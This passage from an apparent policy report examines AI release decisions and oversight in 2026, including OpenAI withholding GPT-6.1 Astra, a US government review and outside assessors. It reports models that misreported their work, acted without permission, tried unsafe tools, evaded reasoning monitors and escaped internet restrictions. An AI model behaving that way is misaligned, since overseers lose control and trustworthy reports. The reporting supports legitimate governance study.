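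This delay involved the kind of everyday harm that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, which shows that a company can wait without a formal threshold. It helped that the fault had been measured. A 12% error rate is much harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling that something is off, and OpenAI had overruled that kind of feeling before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### The model OpenAI withheld

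On 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex the following month. The model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

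Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the model was also less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. A more persistent model may also be more willing to ignore restrictions that get in its way, so OpenAI had to balance persistence against obedience. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

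Waiting was easier for OpenAI than it would have been in May 2024. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and the company had an upgrade to another model and a set of new agents to announce at its developer conference the next day, so it did not need this launch for the event. The leaders of Anthropic and SpaceX, two of its main competitors, had also joined Altman that month in calling for slower development, so OpenAI had less reason to fear that waiting would leave it far behind.

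The company was also under unusual scrutiny. Eight days earlier a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to have no internet access during training, had got round the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. Another serious failure would have been very embarrassing, so caution was also in OpenAI's commercial interest.

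OpenAI had also begun to make delay the default. In August, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff couldn't continue certain training runs until the runs met new requirements, and that the pause would last "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Under such a rule, people who want to move faster have to fix the safeguards first. On the day it withheld the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Towards safety cases* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the procedure was still being planned.

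After a short delay, OpenAI released the next version of Astra on 17 November, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it followed people's intentions. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may well have been better overall than the withheld one, but without a published minimum score, outsiders can't tell whether it met the same standard or OpenAI had lowered the standard.

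A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the pause as part of a general policy. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the company apparently still has some choice about when to involve it.

### The government review of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 a US executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government also used compulsory powers that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic began restoring them on 1 July,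 after the government lifted its restriction on access by foreigners.

US officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small preview for trusted American partners. Officials tested it and raised concerns, and OpenAI made what Altman called "many changes" in "a collaborative back and forth". NDTV reported that, after further meetings, the administration cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, and the company released it to the public later that week. The White House denies that this was an approval, because companies submit their models voluntarily. But OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its two best products and could hardly have felt free to refuse, so Lawfare reasonably described the system as licensing in practice.

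Unlike the companies' own frameworks, the review had an outside judge with the power to delay a launch. It also led to changes before the public got the model. But in his remarks Altman didn't say what the changes were, and *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. That matters because a government could use its power to delay launches to punish a company it disliked, and Anthropic had a tense relationship with the administration.

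The officials were mainly concerned that the new models could find weaknesses in code for hackers to exploit. A model could presumably pass a review focused on this risk and still give teenagers terrible advice.

### Outside auditors and assessors

On 29 September six leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the findings, according to CityNews. In December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start before they know exactly what to measure.

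An audit of this kind can establish that a company has a rule against releasing models that fail a certain test, and that the company followed it. The audit doesn't decide whether a model is released. The company still chooses the test and the passing score, unless the new standards set them.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the assessors would get some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needed. For example, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests.

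thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that in September Altman had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that this fell short. Apollo's terms show the compromise. Its six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

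These terms are much better than none, because readers will at least know where evidence is missing. The assessors will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, mostly during training and internal use. They cannot stop a launch, and flattery in ordinary conversations isn't their main subject.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out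 misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best argument for giving outsiders confidential access. A reader of the published report would have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk, but with too much confidence in the safeguards. If models become more capable and the safeguards don't improve, a release that looks safe on the public evidence could be unsafe.

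### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers of advanced models must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, notify the state of serious safety incidents, and protect employees who report dangers. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but it doesn't test or approve models before release.

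The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code asks for independent outside evaluators in many cases, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer still carries out most of the assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the European Commission, unlike California, can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

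OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. But the Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold for harm. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it covers events that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or injuries.

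But the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so 60 separate suicides that a chatbot contributed to over a year would not meet the definition. The EU's code comes somewhat closer to covering everyday use, because its list of risks includes harmful manipulation. It mainly addresses manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions, though, so it would be hard to apply to a chatbot that flatters one lonely user into a bad decision.

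A government can still take action when a company assesses its own models. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, ITPro reported. A court may eventually decide whether OpenAI's judgement was good enough, but only after the incidents have happened.

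### Who checks for everyday harm?

Of the outside judges, the one with the most power over launches in 2026 was concerned mainly with national security:

| Judge | Main concern | Can it stop a release? | Does it cover everyday harm to users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company launch tests | Known faults, including replies about suicide | Yes, if executives agree | Yes, but the company chooses the tests |
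| OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks | Catastrophes | Yes, if executives agree | No |
| US government review | Hacking and national security | In practice, yes | No |
| Auditors under the accord | Whether internal controls work | No | Depends on the standards due in January 2027 |
| Assessors such as METR and Apollo | Models acting against people's intentions | No | Very little |
| California's law on advanced models | Catastrophes | No | No |
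| EU rules for the most capable models | Large-scale risks, including manipulation | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Partly |

Other laws focus more directly on users. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs, to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to remind users to take breaks when the operator knows they are minors. People injured because an operator broke these rules can sue. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT may count as a companion if it maintains a relationship with a user over many conversations. The law doesn't require any particular test result, so an operator can comply and still release a model whose replies have become worse.

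A revised EU law on defective products, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software and covers medically recognised harm to mental health. It could make a flattering or dangerous chatbot expensive for its maker, which gives the maker a reason to test more carefully. But an injured user will have to bring the claim, and the company will still decide alone whether to release the chatbot.
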